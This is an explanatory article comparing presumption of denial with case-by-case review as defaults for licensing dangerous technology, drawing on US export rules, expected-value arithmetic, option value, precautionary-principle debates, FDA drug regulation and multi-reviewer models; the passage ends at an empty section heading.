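# Presumption of denial and case-by-case review as defaults for access to dangerous technology

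## What the two defaults are and how an application is decided

Presumption of denial and case-by-case review are two policies a government agency can apply to requests to export, acquire or use a dangerous technology. Under a presumption of denial, the agency refuses an application unless the applicant shows why it deserves an exception. Under case-by-case review, the agency judges each application on its facts and favours no outcome in advance. Both phrases come from American export licensing, but the same choice arises wherever a government requires permission in advance, for instance for laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. It arose for AI models in June 2026, when the US government issued an export order against two models made by Anthropic.

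The default matters mainly when the file leaves the reviewer unsure. It should make little difference to an application that is plainly harmless or plainly dangerous, since a competent reviewer will decide it the same way under either policy.

Several US departments license exports. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) explains that the State Department licenses munitions, the Treasury administers restrictions based on sanctions, and the Commerce Department licenses "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security handles licensing under the Export Administration Regulations. Most of the terms used to describe the defaults come from those regulations.

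### Five stances, from ban to exception

The strictest stance is a flat ban, a prohibition that leaves nothing to apply for. "You may not export any Schedule 2 chemical" to a country outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, runs the rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Prohibition on exports and imports of Schedule 2 chemicals*. (Schedule 2 is one of the treaty's lists of toxic chemicals and their precursors.)

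A strict licensing rule can be close to a ban. For the same chemicals and countries, the Export Administration Regulations set a licence requirement and add that applications "generally will be denied", according to eCFR's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a page of the government's online edition of its regulations. The rule in eCFR's *Licensing policy regarding persons sanctioned pursuant to specified statutes* is even closer to a ban. An exporter may still apply, but if any party to the deal is under one of the listed sanctions, the Bureau "will deny any" application, whatever other policy might apply.

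The Bureau of Industry and Security uses all three middle stances in its controls on items for making supercomputers and advanced chips. The February 2025 text of its *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* sets a "presumption of denial" for applications to supply buyers in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, or companies headquartered in those countries that operate elsewhere. It sets a "presumption of approval" for buyers from the United States or a listed partner country, provided no company from an embargoed country owns a majority of the buyer. All other applications get case-by-case review.

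The same rule also gives case-by-case review to some applications that would otherwise face the presumption of denial. These include applications for certain chips, other than the powerful ones sold for data centres, and for items where a foreign-made product does the same job and needs no US licence. The second exception is based on foreign availability, meaning that a refused applicant can get an equivalent item from a supplier outside the regime. If the applicant does so, the American seller loses a sale and the refusal may prevent very little.

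Case-by-case review can sound like permission when it replaces a stricter default. In Export Compliance Daily's *US Has Removed Big Barrier to Space Launch Vehicle Exports, Official Says* (2025), an official said of a newly relaxed rule on rockets, "It's not an automatic approval." The outcome is open at the start, but the review often applies a fixed test. For chemical and biological items, the Bureau of Industry and Security asks whether an export would make a "material contribution" to weapons, and refuses the application if it would.

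The licence exception is the loosest of the five, and the exporter files no application to use it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exceptions* defines it as an authorisation to export "under stated conditions" something that would otherwise need a licence.

| Stance | Can the exporter apply? | Outcome if the file proves nothing | Who must supply evidence to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
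| Flat ban | No | No export | Nobody can |
| Presumption of denial | Yes | Refusal | The applicant |
| Case-by-case review | Yes | Open | Not assigned |
| Presumption of approval | Yes | Approval | The agency |
| Licence exception | No need | Export goes ahead if it meets the conditions | The agency, after the fact |

A "policy of denial" falls somewhere between a flat ban and a presumption of denial. The July 2026 text of eCFR's *Sanctions against Russia and Belarus* contains two versions. The Bureau applies a policy of denial "in all cases" to foreign-made items bound for Russian and Belarusian military buyers. It also applies a policy of denial to most other goods, but considers listed types of application case by case, including those for flight safety, humanitarian needs and companies winding down their operations in Russia. For these, the reviewer asks whether the deal would benefit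 the Russian or Belarusian government or defence sector. A licence exception allows items for use by the news media without an application, even in Russia.

Neither the Russia rule nor the chip rule defines its phrase, so the difference has to be inferred from how the Bureau uses them. Under the policy of denial for Russia, the agency wrote the exceptions in advance and an applicant has to fit one. The presumption of denial in the chip rule leaves more room for an applicant to argue for an exception that nobody foresaw. This distinction is an interpretation of the texts, and the Bureau does not hold to it strictly. *License Application Review Policy* (2022), a set of answers to exporters' questions from the Bureau of Industry and Security, introduces the Russian policy of denial with the remark that review "relies on the facts and circumstances of each transaction". An exporter can learn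 more about how firm a default is from the exceptions listed under it than from its name.

### The licence requirement and the review policy

A licence requirement is a rule that an activity may not go ahead without official permission. A review policy is the agency's published approach to applications for that permission. The regulations state the two separately. In its national security controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security puts "License requirements" in one paragraph and "Licensing policy" in the next. The Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that the government considers a risk, has a column for each. In the 2014 Code of Federal Regulations, for example, the entry for a computer business in Afghanistan gives the licence requirement as "For all items subject to the EAR" and the review policy as "Presumption of denial".

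A single license requirement can have several review policies. For a group of listed telecoms companies, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case if the item supports only equipment below the 5G level, and presumes denial for everything else. The national security controls set a general policy of approval for civilian buyers in China and a presumption of denial for items that would make a material contribution to Chinese weapons systems. If an application falls under more than one policy, the reviewer applies the most restrictive one.

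The government can also change the licence requirement or the review policy separately. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed only the review policy, moving certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The Bureau can also create a requirement without a general rule, by telling a single company that a particular export needs a licence because the risk of misuse is unacceptable. Trade lawyers call this notice an is-informed letter. Under the chip rule, a senior official may give the notice orally if a written version follows within two working days. Such a letter can stop a shipment at once, and the company must then find out how the Bureau will treat an application.

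### One application from filing to appeal

Suppose an American firm wants to sell a controlled machine tool to a factory abroad. If it does not know how the regulations classify the tool, it can ask the Bureau, which has 14 days to answer. If the sale needs a licence, the firm files an application, which is free because the U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls* forbids any fee.

The steps after that are the same whichever review policy applies, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* sets them out. Within nine days of registering an application in its electronic system, the Bureau must check the classification, ask for missing information, return the application if no licence is needed, decide it, or refer it to other departments. Defense looks mainly at national security and regional stability, Energy at nuclear proliferation, and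 State at a wider list that includes missile technology, terrorism and crime control.

Each department has 30 days from the referral to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must state its reasons and cite a basis in both statute and regulation. A department that gives no such answer in time is treated as having no objection. This is a minor case of a deemed decision, the outcome the law assigns when a reviewer misses a deadline.

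If the departments disagree, the application goes to the Operating Committee, whose chair decides within 14 days and may hear the applicant in person. Any department that objects has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, and a Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, must sign the request. That committee votes within 11 days. A dissenting department then has five days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, which the Secretary of Commerce chairs, and the head of the department must make the request. The Board also votes within 11 days, and a dissenting department has five more days to appeal to the President. The time limits for the full process total 90 days, which is also the deadline for the Bureau to resolve an application or send it to the President.

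The seniority rules presumably keep small disagreements at the lower levels of the dispute process, but they don't prevent them from entering it. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a study by Congress's audit office, reports that officials said their departments had at times recommended denial simply to trigger the dispute process, because that was how they got information the Bureau had not otherwise shared. A recommendation to deny can therefore mean that a department lacks information, and a count of such recommendations would overstate how many deals reviewers think are dangerous.

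The statute expresses the nonbinding "sense of Congress" that the Secretary of Commerce should make best efforts to finish reviewing applications generally within 30 days. The 90-day limit is firmer, but it excludes time spent waiting for the applicant to answer questions, for officials to check a foreign buyer, or for another government to prepare assurances about how the buyer will use the item. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025, the Bureau processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025 and took 62 days on average.

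In fiscal 2023 the Bureau approved 85% of nearly 38,000 applications, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, and denied 2%, according to Marine Link. The rest were presumably returned without a decision. The denial rate is a poor measure of how strict the regime is, because it combines applications under every review policy and leaves out exporters who read "presumption of denial" and never applied.

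Approval often comes with conditions, which may persuade departments that would otherwise object to agree to a sale. But Defense officials told GAO that, on seven licences, the Bureau had dropped conditions the Operating Committee had agreed to. The Bureau acknowledged removing conditions from five, but said those conditions either repeated the exporter's own assurances or did not apply to the deal. The Bureau can also revoke any licence without notice, which can stop future shipments but does little about a machine already delivered.

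If the Bureau instead intends to deny the application, it must send the firm a notice of intent to deny within five days of that decision. The notice gives the legal basis, the considerations behind the decision so far as secrecy allows, and any changes to the application that would make the Bureau reconsider. The firm has 20 days to respond. Unless the Bureau tells the firm that the decision has changed, the denial becomes final on the 45th day after the notice.

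The firm then has 45 days to appeal. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review*, the appeal goes to the Under Secretary who heads the Bureau, so the agency that refused the licence also decides the appeal. The Under Secretary may grant or refuse an informal hearing, but must decide within a "reasonable time" and give written reasons. That decision is final within the department. The denial stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary suspends it. If the dispute reaches court, the government may show the judge classified evidence that the firm never sees. An applicant with a good case therefore has most to gain from making it early, while the departments are still writing their recommendations or in the 20 days after the notice.

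### When approval is worth the risk

A reviewer can make two kinds of error. A wrongful approval allows a harmful use, and a wrongful refusal blocks a harmless one. Any default accepts more of one error to reduce the other, and this tradeoff can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

Let B be the benefit of a legitimate use, H the harm of a misuse, and p the chance that this applicant will misuse the technology. Approval brings the benefit with probability 1 − p and the harm with probability p, so its expected value is (1 − p)B − pH. Refusal brings neither, and counts as zero. The reviewer should approve only if

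(1 − p)B > pH, which rearranges to p < B/(B + H).

The right-hand side is the approval threshold. If the harm from a misuse, H, equals the benefit from a legitimate use, B, the threshold is one half, and the reviewer should approve anyone who is more likely to be honest than not. For dangerous technologies, H is much larger than B. If H = 99B, for example, the threshold is B/(100B), or 1%.

Suppose also that 2% of applicants would cause the harm if approved. This base rate of misuse is the best estimate of p for an applicant the reviewer knows nothing else about. Since 2% is above 1%, the reviewer should refuse an unexamined application, even though 98% of applicants are harmless.

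Suppose the agency now examines each file, catching 80% of harmful applicants and clearing 90% of harmless ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 applicants at base rates of 2% and 10%, with value measured in units of B.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Base rate 2% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful applicants | 20 | 100 |
| Harmful applicants cleared (wrongful approvals) | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless applicants cleared | 882 | 810 |
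| Harmless applicants refused (wrongful refusals) | 98 | 90 |
| Chance of misuse among those cleared | 0.45% | 2.4% |
| Value of approving everyone | −1,000 | −9,000 |
| Value of approving those cleared | +486 | −1,170 |
| Value of refusing everyone | 0 | 0 |

At a base rate of 2%, an applicant who passes review carries a risk of about 0.45%, well under the threshold, so approval is right. At a base rate of 10%, an applicant who passes an equally accurate review carries a risk of about 2.4%, so refusal stands because the risk is above the threshold.

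A review of this quality is useful only when the base rate is between about 0.13% and 4.3%. Above that range, even an applicant who passes is too risky to approve, and the agency might as well refuse everyone without a review. Below it, nearly everyone who fails is a false alarm, so even an applicant who fails is safe enough to approve, and the agency might as well approve everyone without a review. A better review widens the range in both directions.

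The formula is a rough guide because its inputs are uncertain. Nobody observes the base rate of misuse directly, and H is often a guess about an event that has never happened. Counting refusal as zero also assumes that a refused applicant goes without the technology, which can be false if foreign suppliers offer it. The formula also leaves out approval with conditions, such as a limit on quantity, which may lower H, or a right to inspect the buyer's premises, which may lower p. It is still useful for showing that two people who disagree about a default must disagree about the stakes, the applicants or the quality of the review.

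### The burden of proof

A presumption settles how much evidence it takes to move an application across the threshold, and who must supply it.

In the same example, a base rate of 2% means there are 49 harmless applicants for every harmful one, and the 1% threshold requires 99. The evidence in the file must therefore be about twice as likely to turn up for a harmless applicant as for a harmful one. At a base rate of 10%, the odds start at 9 to 1, and the evidence must be eleven times as likely. Harmless applicants are 4.5 times as likely to pass the review, since 90% of them pass and 20% of harmful ones do. Passing is more than enough at a base rate of 2%, but less than half of what is needed at 10%. A presumption of denial makes sense as a judgement that a whole class of applicants starts above the risk threshold, and it should be harder to rebut the further above it they start.

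American law on private imaging satellites puts the burden on the government rather than the applicant. Under the rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *License grant or denial*, the Secretary of Commerce "will presume that the applicant will comply" with the law and the licence unless there is "specific, credible evidence to the contrary". An application with little evidence either way is therefore granted. By contrast, the Bureau will generally refuse exports of ricin and saxitoxin, two lethal toxins, to members of the Chemical Weapons Convention unless the export meets four conditions. These include a permitted purpose, such as medical research, and a quantity justified by that purpose. An application that fails to address any one of the four is refused. The exporter at least knows from these conditions what it has to show, which it would not know from a bare "presumption of denial".

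Who carries the burden of proof matters more because officials rarely check buyers in person. In fiscal 2025 the Bureau handled some 30,500 applications and completed 54 checks on foreign buyers before shipment and 1,786 afterwards. For nearly all applications, reviewers relied on intelligence reports and what the applicant had submitted. The applicant usually knows the buyer best but also wants the sale, so it may be tempted to mislead reviewers. To guard against this, the regulations treat a licence obtained with a false statement as void from the day of issue. They also let reviewers count it against an application if the buyer or its government blocks a check.

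Case-by-case review formally assigns the burden to no one, but in practice the applicant still carries a good part of it, since the Bureau can return a file that lacks crucial information. An exporter who cannot document its customer may well fail under either default, but the agency has to justify the denial differently in writing. Under a presumption of denial it can cite the presumption and the gap in the file, while under case-by-case review it needs a reason specific to the deal.

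## The case for presuming denial

An agency that refuses an application today can approve it next year, a possibility the approval threshold leaves out. Approval is harder to reverse, because revoking a licence does not recover a machine already delivered or a method already published. Supporters of a presumption of denial start from this difference. They also argue that cases the rules don't cover should default to the safer outcome, that the applicant is best placed to supply evidence, and that officials need a rule they can cite when refusing a powerful applicant.

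### Waiting keeps an option open

Economists worked out the value of waiting by studying land use. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can, in important cases, justify restricting it. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument as a choice over two periods. An owner can develop a tract of land now, which is permanent, or preserve it and remain free to develop it later. If the owner will know more by the second period, preserving the land now has a value that a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves out.

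The same reasoning applies to a licence. Suppose a new technology brings a benefit of 10 a year for two years, and nobody can undo its approval once given. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it does harm of 150 in the second year. Laboratory tests during the first year will show whether it is dangerous.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Approve now | 10 + 10 − (0.1 × 150) | 5 |
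| Refuse for good | No benefit, no harm | 0 |
| Wait, then approve if the tests show it is safe | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Wait, but learn nothing | Approving in year two is worth 10 − 15 = −5, so refuse | 0 |

If an agency had to make a final decision now, it would approve, since 5 is better than 0. If it can wait for the tests, it should refuse for now, because waiting has the higher expected value even though it loses a year of benefit. This holds even if the agency is not risk-averse.

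Fisher measures option value as the difference between the value of waiting with new information and the value of waiting without it, which is 9 here. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines it more narrowly as the gain over the best choice available without waiting, which is 4.

Fisher and the OECD both stress that delay has no benefit unless the decision maker learns from it. In the example, the tests would have to detect a dangerous technology at least five times in seven for waiting to be better than immediate approval. An agency that presumes denial on these grounds should therefore be able to name the evidence it is waiting for and who is producing it.

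*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) challenges the argument at this point. It responds to proposals such as the 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Gans argues that if harms appear only when people use a technology, regulators learn nothing from a pause. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each period, with a 30% chance that it also does damage of 50 in each period. Adopting it produces an expected loss of 5 in the first period. But use reveals whether the technology is harmful, and the 70% chance that it can safely continue is worth 7 in the second period. Ignoring discounting, adoption is worth 2 overall, while refusal is worth nothing.

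This result depends on being able to withdraw the technology once the damage appears. Gans finds that the reason for caution returns when adoption is irreversible, although limited early use may still be worthwhile for the lessons learned. He also mainly considers moderate harms, such as lost jobs and misinformation. His objection is weaker for a technology whose first serious misuse could be a disaster.

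Other models also support a policy between full release and refusal. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that gradual adoption is best when society can learn about the risks over time. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) allows for learning both from use and from waiting, and recommends "adaptive speed limits" on development. A presumption of denial could accommodate these findings by exempting small trials. But some technologies are easy to copy, and if a trial user can leak the design, a small release may be as irreversible as a large one.

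Refusal can be hard to reverse too. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) points out that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs one way. If a government delays an oil project for five years, nobody gets the oil when they otherwise would have. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* adds that governments rarely repeal regulations, so a refusal intended as temporary may last.

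A presumption of denial is easier to revisit than a ban, since a refused applicant can return with better evidence. But some applicants will have closed the product line or moved to another field by then. The option value of waiting may also be small compared with ordinary disagreements about costs and benefits. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but conventional questions about what the forests were worth mattered considerably more.

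### Gaps in the rules should fail safely

The second argument comes from computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder proposed eight principles for designing systems that control access to stored information. One is "fail-safe defaults", which they credit to E. Glaser. A system that follows it grants access only when there is a reason to permit it, rather than granting access unless there is a reason to exclude the user.

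The two designs can give identical results until somebody makes a mistake. If an administrator forgets to add a name to a list of permitted users, a legitimate user cannot open a file, complains, and gets access. If the missing name belonged on a list of barred users, an intruder can read the file, perhaps without anyone noticing. Designers of large systems will always overlook something, so Saltzer and Schroeder want the overlooked cases to end in refusal.

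Regulators also overlook things, especially when a technology is new. The argument about detecting mistakes partly applies here too. An exporter who is wrongly refused has a reason to complain, while a wrongful approval may stay hidden until the buyer misuses the item. But some people harmed by a presumption of denial will never complain, such as exporters who decided not to apply and patients who would have benefited from an experiment that nobody ran. Wrongful refusals also take longer to correct than in computing. A computer administrator can restore access in minutes, while an exporter must wait weeks before it can appeal.

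A more serious difference is that a government often cannot check every attempt at access. Saltzer and Schroeder pair fail-safe defaults with the principle that the system must do so, but a buyer refused by one government may be able to go to a foreign supplier. The default then governs only one of several routes to the technology.

The computer principle also supports a licence requirement more directly than it supports a presumption of denial. A licence requirement already stops a transaction that nobody has considered. Saltzer and Schroeder call a rule of this kind a "prescript", meant to create "an opportunity for human judgment about the need for access". A presumption of denial applies later, when an official has read the file and is still unsure, and a principle about access lists does little to show how to weigh doubtful evidence.

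The American licensing process does not fail safely throughout, in any case, since a reviewing department's silence helps the exporter.

It may also be unclear which way of failing is safe. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders out but lets people inside leave. If that door jams shut, it still stops burglars but traps people in a fire. Similarly, if a pathogen is useful for both weapons and vaccines, an agency that denies access to it could prevent weapons work but also block vaccine research.

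### The applicant should pay for the proof

Supporters of a presumption of denial argue that the applicant should have to gather the evidence, because the applicant usually knows the deal best and stands to profit from it.

Environmentalists have made the same argument as part of the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against a possible harm before anyone has proved it. In the Wingspread Declaration of 1998, which Sunstein (2003) quotes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists placed the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity "rather than the public". Sunstein also cites the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, who supports shifting the burden because the proponent can best generate the information, but warns that this may lead to overregulation.

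The applicant's advantage in knowledge has limits. An exporter may know what a foreign factory ordered but nothing about its dealings with a weapons programme. Intelligence agencies may know about those dealings, but the government may be unwilling to show the exporter the evidence. The exporter then cannot answer the real objection, however much it spends.

Sunstein remarks that everything depends on what the party with the burden has to show. The president of Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, told Congress in 2002 that risky activities should wait until scientific evidence shows that the damage "will not occur". Hardly any applicant could prove this, so an agency that required it would in effect impose a flat ban. The 2023 letter on AI set a slightly lower standard, that safety protocols should make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

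A better rule lists the facts applicants must establish, as the US rule on ricin does. This works when officials understand the legitimate uses well enough to write the list. It works less well for a general-purpose technology, whose makers may not know what customers will do with it. The burden of proof is also uneven, since a small university laboratory may need much the same paperwork as a large contractor, with less money to prepare it and less to gain from approval.

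### A presumption helps officials refuse

The fourth argument is about incentives. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, observes that politicians may put off precautions with immediate costs and distant benefits. Refusing a licence is one such precaution. A large company can tell a minister how many jobs it will lose this year, but the people whom a misuse would hurt in ten years do not know that they will be affected, so they cannot lobby.

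Under case-by-case review, an official who refuses an application needs a reason specific to that deal, which the company's lawyers can attack. A presumption of denial lets the official instead cite a policy that the government published before the company applied. The government made that commitment in advance, when it was easier to be strict, and the official does not have to build a new case for each refusal.

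The commitment may also discourage weak applications. Suppose a sale would bring a profit of $1 million and a convincing application costs $50,000 to prepare. A firm that thinks it has a 30% chance of approval expects to gain $300,000 before that cost, so it applies. If a presumption of denial cuts that chance to 2%, the expected gain falls to $20,000, which is less than the application costs, so the firm doesn't apply. Reviewers then have more time for the remaining applications.

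This helps only if harmful applicants are more likely to give up than harmless ones. An honest firm may give up because it has other customers, while a weapons programme may want the item badly enough to keep trying and to forge its documents well. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 applicants were harmful. If the presumption leads half of the harmless ones to drop out and all the harmful ones stay, the base rate of misuse rises from 2% to about 3.9%.

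A company powerful enough to pressure an official may also be able to get the policy changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security can replace a presumption of denial for a whole class of goods, as it did in 2026 for certain chips bound for China. Supporters can reasonably reply that a policy change is public, so opponents can contest it, while pressure over a single application may never become known. But the commitment then holds only to the extent that changing the policy is politically difficult.

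### Refusing also carries risks

Sunstein's main objection is to precaution as a general rule. In its strong form, the precautionary principle requires regulation whenever there is a plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Sunstein argues that this principle "leads in no direction at all", because regulation creates risks too. An agency that must avoid any step that might cause harm can neither approve research on a dangerous virus, which might escape, nor refuse it, since refusal might prevent a vaccine.

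Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They feel losses more strongly than gains they never received, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. An official can picture a stolen virus more readily than a vaccine that nobody invented. Governments are also selective. Europe has been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef, but less cautious about mad cow disease, so a general preference for caution can't explain which risks they act on.

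Sunstein does accept weaker forms of precaution. He argues that regulators need not wait for certainty, and suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence, with research when it is weak, disclosure when it is somewhat stronger and controls when it is stronger still. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) also defends special precautions against two kinds of harm. When a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. When a harm could be catastrophic, they should guard against the worst case.

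This narrower principle is the best reply to his own objection. If a wrongful approval could cause a catastrophe and a wrongful refusal would cause a delay, the agency has a reason to lean towards refusal. It still has to compare the two harms, and sometimes the comparison will not help. Research on a dangerous virus might start a pandemic or provide the means to stop one, so either approving or refusing it could lead to a catastrophe.

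### What would have to be true

Presuming denial is justified only if the harm from misuse would be large and lasting. If officials can easily reverse the harm, they can approve access, watch what happens and withdraw it if necessary.

The technology should also have few legitimate users, because a general refusal burdens each of them and each may need an exception. An agency can closely examine a dozen reactor operators, but not a million programmers.

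Finally, a refusal will prevent little if the applicant can turn to another supplier. The argument from waiting, unlike the others, also depends on the agency learning something in the meantime.

A government may prefer a flat ban if it thinks the harm is grave enough and the legitimate uses are negligible. Examples are the 2026 ban on dangerous gain-of-function research and the prohibition on superintelligence that some campaigners want. A presumption of denial makes more sense when officials expect a few applications to deserve approval but cannot say in advance which ones.

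## The case for judging each application on its merits

Supporters of case-by-case review want officials to assess each application without leaning towards refusal. They argue that the item alone is often little help in deciding which applications deserve approval. The same machine tool can cut parts for a car factory or a missile plant, and only the facts about the buyer, the quantity and the site distinguish the two sales.

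An agency that rules on the item alone may withhold it from people who would benefit. Seidman gives an example from drug regulation in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977). The heart drug propranolol was unsafe for some patients with asthma or heart failure. Some of them could have taken two related drugs sold in Britain, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved either. The FDA could in practice only keep a drug from nearly everyone or let every doctor prescribe it almost freely. An export licence covers a particular transaction, so a licensing agency can approve an item for one buyer and refuse it to another.

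### What a review is worth

In the earlier example, with a 2% base rate of misuse and H = 99B, refusing everyone yields nothing and approving everyone loses about 1.00B per applicant. A review that clears 90% of harmless applicants and 20% of harmful ones yields

(0.98 × 0.9 × B) − (0.02 × 0.2 × 99B) = 0.882B − 0.396B ≈ 0.49B,

less the cost of the review. Without reading the files, the agency could do no better than refuse everyone, so a review is worth paying for if it costs less than 0.49B. If a legitimate sale is worth $100,000, the agency should be willing to spend up to about $49,000 on each file. A perfect reviewer would be worth 0.98B, so this fallible one delivers half of the possible gain.

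An agency that presumes denial can also review each application, and at this base rate it should approve the applicants who pass. It loses value mainly because some people never apply. Suppose, as before, that the presumption leads half of the harmless applicants to give up while all the harmful ones persist. Out of the original 1,000, the same review clears 441 harmless applicants instead of 882, and still clears 4 harmful ones. The total value falls from 486B to 45B. If half of the harmful applicants also gave up, it would be 243B. The case against a presumption of denial therefore depends heavily on which applicants it discourages.

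### Losses that nobody sees

An exporter who never applied leaves no record, and neither does a product that nobody developed. The classic attempt to measure such losses concerns a 1962 change in American drug law. Until then, a manufacturer could sell a new drug unless the FDA rejected it within 60 days. After thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress ended this automatic approval and required manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe.

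Far fewer new drugs were introduced after the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), count 233 new chemical entities (compounds not previously sold) in 1957–1961 and 76 in 1967–1971. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the law had done consumers more harm than good. By Peltzman's figures, as Seidman reports them, consumers saved about $100 million a year by buying fewer ineffective drugs. But they lost $300–400 million from having fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million from weaker competition. The net loss was $250–350 million a year.

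Peltzman used data from 1948–1962 to estimate how many new drugs companies would have introduced in response to demand without the law, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the law. Grabowski and colleagues object that the shortfall probably had other causes too. Thalidomide may have made doctors and manufacturers more cautious whatever Congress did, researchers may already have made the easier discoveries, and scientific advances had made safety testing more expensive.

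The FDA replied that the number of important new drugs had held steady. Grabowski and colleagues answer that most academic lists of important drugs also show a decline. At a Senate hearing in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug available in Britain but not in the United States. Peltzman, who was not a pharmacologist, declined, and said that his estimate also covered drugs that nobody had developed. Wrongful refusals usually present this difficulty, because an estimate of their effects can be roughly right even if nobody can name a victim.

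The pharmacologist William Wardell then named specific drugs by comparing what doctors could prescribe in the United States and Britain. In 1974 the head of the FDA's Bureau of Drugs conceded that some of the foreign drugs offered gains in effectiveness, safety or convenience. But Seidman notes that other side effects of the two British heart drugs came to light after doctors in Britain began using them, so even a named example can be less clear than it looks. An economist working for a government review panel concluded that the evidence did not allow a firm judgement on the law's overall effect on consumers.

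Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, finds that faster vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, and notes that patients waiting for an approved treatment may turn to unsafe ones outside the FDA's control. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who blame the 1962 law for six decades of lost lives. The evidence in the original dispute is too weak to support such a confident claim, but it does suggest that some patients were worse off.

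Peltzman's argument also gives only partial support to case-by-case review, because the FDA was already judging each drug individually. He objected to the amount of proof the law required. An agency with no formal presumption of denial can still refuse too often if its officials fear only mistaken approvals. The FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, complained that hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count, while his staff could not find one on a failure to approve a drug.

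### Adding a second and third reviewer

An agency can reduce mistakes by having more than one person review each application. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, study how organisations combine the judgements of people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), they work out how many reviewers an organisation should have when any one of them can veto a project. Each additional reviewer stops more bad projects but also more good ones.

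The table applies their approach to the example, assuming that the reviewers are equally good, make their mistakes independently and cost nothing.

| Rule for approval | Harmful applicants cleared, per 1,000 | Harmless applicants refused, per 1,000 | Value per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer approves | 4 | 98 | 0.49B |
| Two reviewers must both approve | 0.8 | 186 | 0.71B |
| Three reviewers must all approve | 0.16 | 266 | 0.70B |
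| Two out of three must approve | 2.1 | 27 | 0.75B |
| Either of two may approve | 7.2 | 10 | 0.26B |

The second veto stops 3.2 of the 4 harmful applicants who got past the first reviewer. This prevents about 317B of harm but also denies licences to 88 harmless applicants. Less than one harmful applicant is then left for a third reviewer to find. A third veto prevents about 63B of harm but blocks another 79 harmless applicants, so adding it leaves the agency slightly worse off.

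Sah and Stiglitz give a formula for the best number of vetoes. If each reviewer approves a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with probability p₂, then n vetoes are worth p₁ⁿ − βp₂ⁿ, where β is the expected loss from approving all the bad projects divided by the expected gain from approving all the good ones. This value is highest when

n = ln(β × ln p₂ / ln p₁) / ln(p₁/p₂).

Here p₁ is 0.9, p₂ is 0.2 and β is 1.98/0.98, or about 2.02, so n is about 2.3. A worse pool of applicants raises the best number, and more expensive reviews lower it.

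Adding reviewers can also change which default is right. At a base rate of 10%, a single review was too weak to justify approving anyone, but two independent reviewers, each with a veto, would yield 0.33B per applicant, and three would yield 0.58B. An agency that can arrange independent reviews therefore has less need for a strict default, even if many of its applicants are dangerous.

A majority vote of three reviewers does better than giving each of two reviewers a veto, because one reviewer's mistake can be outvoted. But if all three read every file, the agency pays for three reviews per applicant, compared with about 1.9 when a second reviewer reads only the files that the first has cleared. In that case, the majority rule is worth the extra reviews only if each review costs less than about 3% of B.

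All these gains depend on reviewers making different mistakes. Government departments often read the same application and the same intelligence reports, so a well-forged document can fool all of them. Suppose that 2 of the 20 harmful applicants have papers that would fool every reviewer, and that a single reviewer still misses 4 in total, including those 2. A second veto raises the yield only to about 0.57B. If every department copied the first one's answer, the yield would stay at 0.49B.

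Departments may also review applications less carefully when they expect others to check, or defer to whichever department has the strongest views. Their different specialities help, since an Energy Department expert may notice a nuclear use that Commerce missed. In any case, no American department has a full veto over exports, because the others can outvote it.

### Discretion and its abuses

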